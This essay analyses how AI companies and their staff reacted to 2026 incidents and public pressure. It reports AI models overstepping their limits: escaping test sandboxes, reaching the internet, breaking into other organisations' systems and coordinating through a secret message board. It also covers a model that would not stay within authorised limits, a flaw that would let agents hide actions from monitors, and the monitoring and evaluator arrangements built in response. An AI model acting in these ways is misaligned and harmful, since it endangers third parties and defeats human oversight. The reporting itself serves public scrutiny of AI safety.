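| 20 September | A research model reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses again | Incident and change in practice |
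| 28 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Change in practice |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | Change in practice |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR staff have employee-level access | Change in practice |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors | Statement |

### An attack that no customer could have noticed

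In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's summary, the models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the models used a secret message board to plan the attack.

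The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It had no users who could complain, as GPT-4o's users could about its flattery, so only OpenAI's staff could have caught the problem early. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, weeks before the attack, the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

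By 29 July OpenAI (2026) was working with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. The two groups published a 91-page report on 26 August, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. METR says it takes no payment for its risk assessments. Though narrow, the investigation put outsiders inside OpenAI weeks before anyone promised embedded evaluators.

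### Why OpenAI paused in August

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools with access to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later set up a more restricted way to run code and checked each task before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

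OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the activity looks like a serious security violation and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, staff should stop an attack like July's about an hour after the system first detects it. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers.

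OpenAI gave slightly different reasons to different audiences. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the work had become more urgent because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. But OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The second version is more flattering because it presents the pause as foresight. Fortune also notes that OpenAI's policy required it to pause development of a model that reached the Critical level.

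The dates suggest the attack mattered more than OpenAI told reporters. If the two-week pause had ended by the time OpenAI disclosed it, it began no later than 4 August, three days before the company announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Staff may have seen early results sooner, so the policy could still have played a part. The government doesn't seem to have ordered anything. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

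Coxon's post can't have caused any of this, but other public pressure might have. By 18 August the attack had been in the news for a month and the employees' letter had been out for three weeks. The letter appears to be the appeal to the US government that Clark reported, with about 1,337 signatures. OpenAI called its pause "pacing", the word in the letter's title. That is good evidence that the letter affected how OpenAI described the pause, but weak evidence that it affected the decision to pause.

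Anthropic may already have been pausing some training in August 2026 when it said it had no need to. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations during tests, and the press attributed the pause to those hacks.

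### What staff were doing before the public noticed

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Understanding AI reports that the post got more than 170 million views and that CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him.

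Coxon's colleagues already knew the argument. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to a *New York Times* report republished by The Irish Times. The reporters spoke to a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Nine people said that staff at three of the companies had met after the July attack to discuss what to do, and that many had agreed the industry was building AI too fast. Coxon said the attack had increased his worries. The alarm that began with the attack spread privately among staff and reached the general public about two months later.

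Public attention made it easier for AI company staff to speak out. Within four days of the resignation, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind had all expressed their fears under their own names. Connor Leahy, whose organisation ControlAI lobbies for regulation, told the *Times* that people had kept quiet for years because they were afraid of seeming too extreme. He has an interest in attributing the silence to fear, but the timing supports his account, and nothing suggests that these three changed their minds that week.

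Some employees also asked their executives for a pause. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She urged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

All this suggests that some of the people building AI are alarmed, not only commentators. Coxon worked directly on making models more capable. But the evidence doesn't show how many practitioners agree with him. People who talk to reporters about their fears are likely to be more afraid than their colleagues, and even the 1,337 people who signed are a small share of the staff at these companies. Few of the researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry,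 but most of them worked in universities, and they answered two years before the attack. Staff at the leading companies may be much more worried than other researchers, or a worried minority may have become more visible.

### Four days from a resignation to a promise

Amodei published his essay of about 3,800 words on the Saturday after Coxon's post. It sets out several steps, the first of which a company could take alone. Each leading developer would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this.

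The later steps depend on other people. Amodei wanted democratic governments to help the companies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He also hoped for agreements with authoritarian countries, and thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself the hardest. He argued that slowing AI progress from extremely fast to only somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

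Coxon's resignation came before the promise and may have prompted it, but four days is a short time to plan such a programme and write such a long essay. Amodei could have started earlier. Anthropic's staff were also pressing for caution that week, so he had reason to respond to them even if nobody outside the company had read the post. The publicity probably affected when and how prominently he made the promise. The promise's content owed more to people such as METR's researchers, who had been testing models for companies for years.

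Altman called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. His promise had a more obvious cause. OpenAI had just spent a month explaining how its agents escaped, so it could hardly refuse a check that its closest rival had accepted.

OpenAI had also called for mandatory national safety rules a few days before the essay. It wanted common testing requirements, clear rules for reporting incidents, and international work on when development should slow or stop, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman said "pacing" didn't mean stopping. He expected progress to stay rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders can't check that promise, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without it.

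### The second pause and the shelved model

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

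One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the problem, so the pause also protected people who had never used an OpenAI model.

OpenAI's pause began on the day of the incident, so the incident is by far the best explanation for it. The public mood may have affected the scope of the pause. In August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning only on models meant for release, but this time the pause covered its frontier models generally. The wider scope could also have a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI had learned that the August safeguards hadn't worked.

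OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, the day it dismissed the three researchers, and barred the models from the internet. It announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements could have believed that training was still paused.

Public attention is hardest to rule out as an influence in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. That reason is specific and embarrassing, so it is probably true. But companies have some freedom to decide how bad a test result must be before they cancel a launch. OpenAI began releasing the original Astra on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, despite its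 Critical rating. By the end of the month, a newly released model that misbehaved would have done the company much more damage. To know whether that changed the decision, one would need the test results for both models and the standard OpenAI applied to each.

### Why nobody slowed down together

In response to the September proposals, Mark Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown, citing Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety concerns. Jensen Huang and President Trump also opposed slowing down.

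Even companies that wanted to slow down had reasons not to do it together. Competition law generally forbids agreements between rivals to limit production, and two people told the *Times* that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they paused together. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, which is true of measures it takes alone. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, and a long pause could make a company less attractive to investors. OpenAI said it would delay its share sale until at least 2027 while it worked on safety. This is modest evidence that it was willing to give something up, though a company facing investigations also has commercial reasons to wait.

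No American company could by itself answer the objection that a slowdown in California wouldn't bind Chinese start-ups, which already had competitive models. After the American and Chinese leaders met in late September, the US government announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no limit on development.

These obstacles explain fairly well why companies paused some of their own work in the autumn but had announced no joint limit by late November. Each company could pause some work for a few weeks after an incident because its rivals were unlikely to gain much in that time and its engineers had a specific problem to fix. A joint limit would have lasted longer and needed permission from governments that didn't want it.

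### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic carried out its promise first. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what it had to remove. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

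The terms took some negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The Reuters story may have helped settle the last details, but it is unlikely to have produced the arrangement, because six people were already in place. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* connects the arrangement to Amodei's promise of 12 September.

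OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
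| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to escape their developers' control | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mother Jones is harsher still, but its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Transluce, one of the evaluators, provides better evidence, since it had every reason to make the agreement sound good. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* nevertheless calls the access "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce's staff will have six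 weeks of access from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. Transluce also negotiated some protection. It will publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the full, unredacted text.

TheZvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Checking this was one of the main things employee-level access could have allowed, because an outsider who reads internal discussions can see whether a team skipped a test it had promised to run.

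It isn't clear what made OpenAI go ahead. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced it to, citing OpenAI's statement that the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord. But the accord is voluntary, and OpenAI's statement isn't an admission that it was pressured. California sued the company at about the same time over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, 80 in all by the attorney general's count. The suit is a poor explanation for the programme, because Altman had made his promise two months earlier and Transluce had already announced its agreement on 13 November.

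METR and Redwood used such access in a separate pilot earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. By late November, the embedded programmes had not publicly produced a similar case of outsiders finding a fault and the company changing its monitoring.

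No new federal law required any of this. The House of Representatives had begun a seven-week recess in September, and Understanding AI said Congress was unlikely to pass an AI law before the new year. California's suit could eventually force OpenAI to change its practices, but only if the state wins or the company settles.

### Does pressure on AI companies work?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues from that autumn's events that pressure on AI companies has a "pretty remarkable" record, considering how few people work on it. By pressure he means staff who object or resign, journalists who uncover information, and experts and campaigners who explain what a company has done wrong. He thinks it works partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that their staff will decide they work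 for the villains, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people.

Wiblin's example from Anthropic is a draft federal bill that the company had circulated privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to dangerous training, and would have to persuade a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent. An order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which would have cancelled much of what California and New York had just enacted. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the part about state laws. By Wiblin's own account, the revision still didn't seem to let states halt training.

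Critics therefore won a partial concession on the proposal's wording, but the change did not require engineers to do anything differently. If Congress ever passes a version of the bill, the change could matter a great deal, since it would affect which safety laws companies must obey.

The fear of losing staff is plausible, and Altman's assurance to his employees in the week of Coxon's resignation is consistent with it. The dismissals three weeks later are harder to explain this way, because a company desperate to keep its safety researchers would be reluctant to fire three of them at once. Managers may, however, worry more about losing many engineers than about losing a few people they suspect of leaks. The fear could also have contributed to the August pauses, since staff were already meeting in July. OpenAI didn't give it as a reason, but it wouldn't want to advertise how much leverage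 its employees have. Internal messages from those weeks could settle the question, and the lawsuits may make some of them public.

Wiblin writes as an advocate. He asks Anthropic's employees to speak up against the bill, and people are more likely to join a campaign if they think such campaigns usually win. He does grant that Anthropic had good reason to fear giving the Trump administration wide powers over AI companies. But a track record has to include the failures. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about AGI. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Their warnings were much like Coxon's, but neither led two chief executives to promise outside evaluators within a week, as his did. Coxon resigned after a summer in which AI agents had broken into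 real companies, so his readers had a recent example of what he feared.
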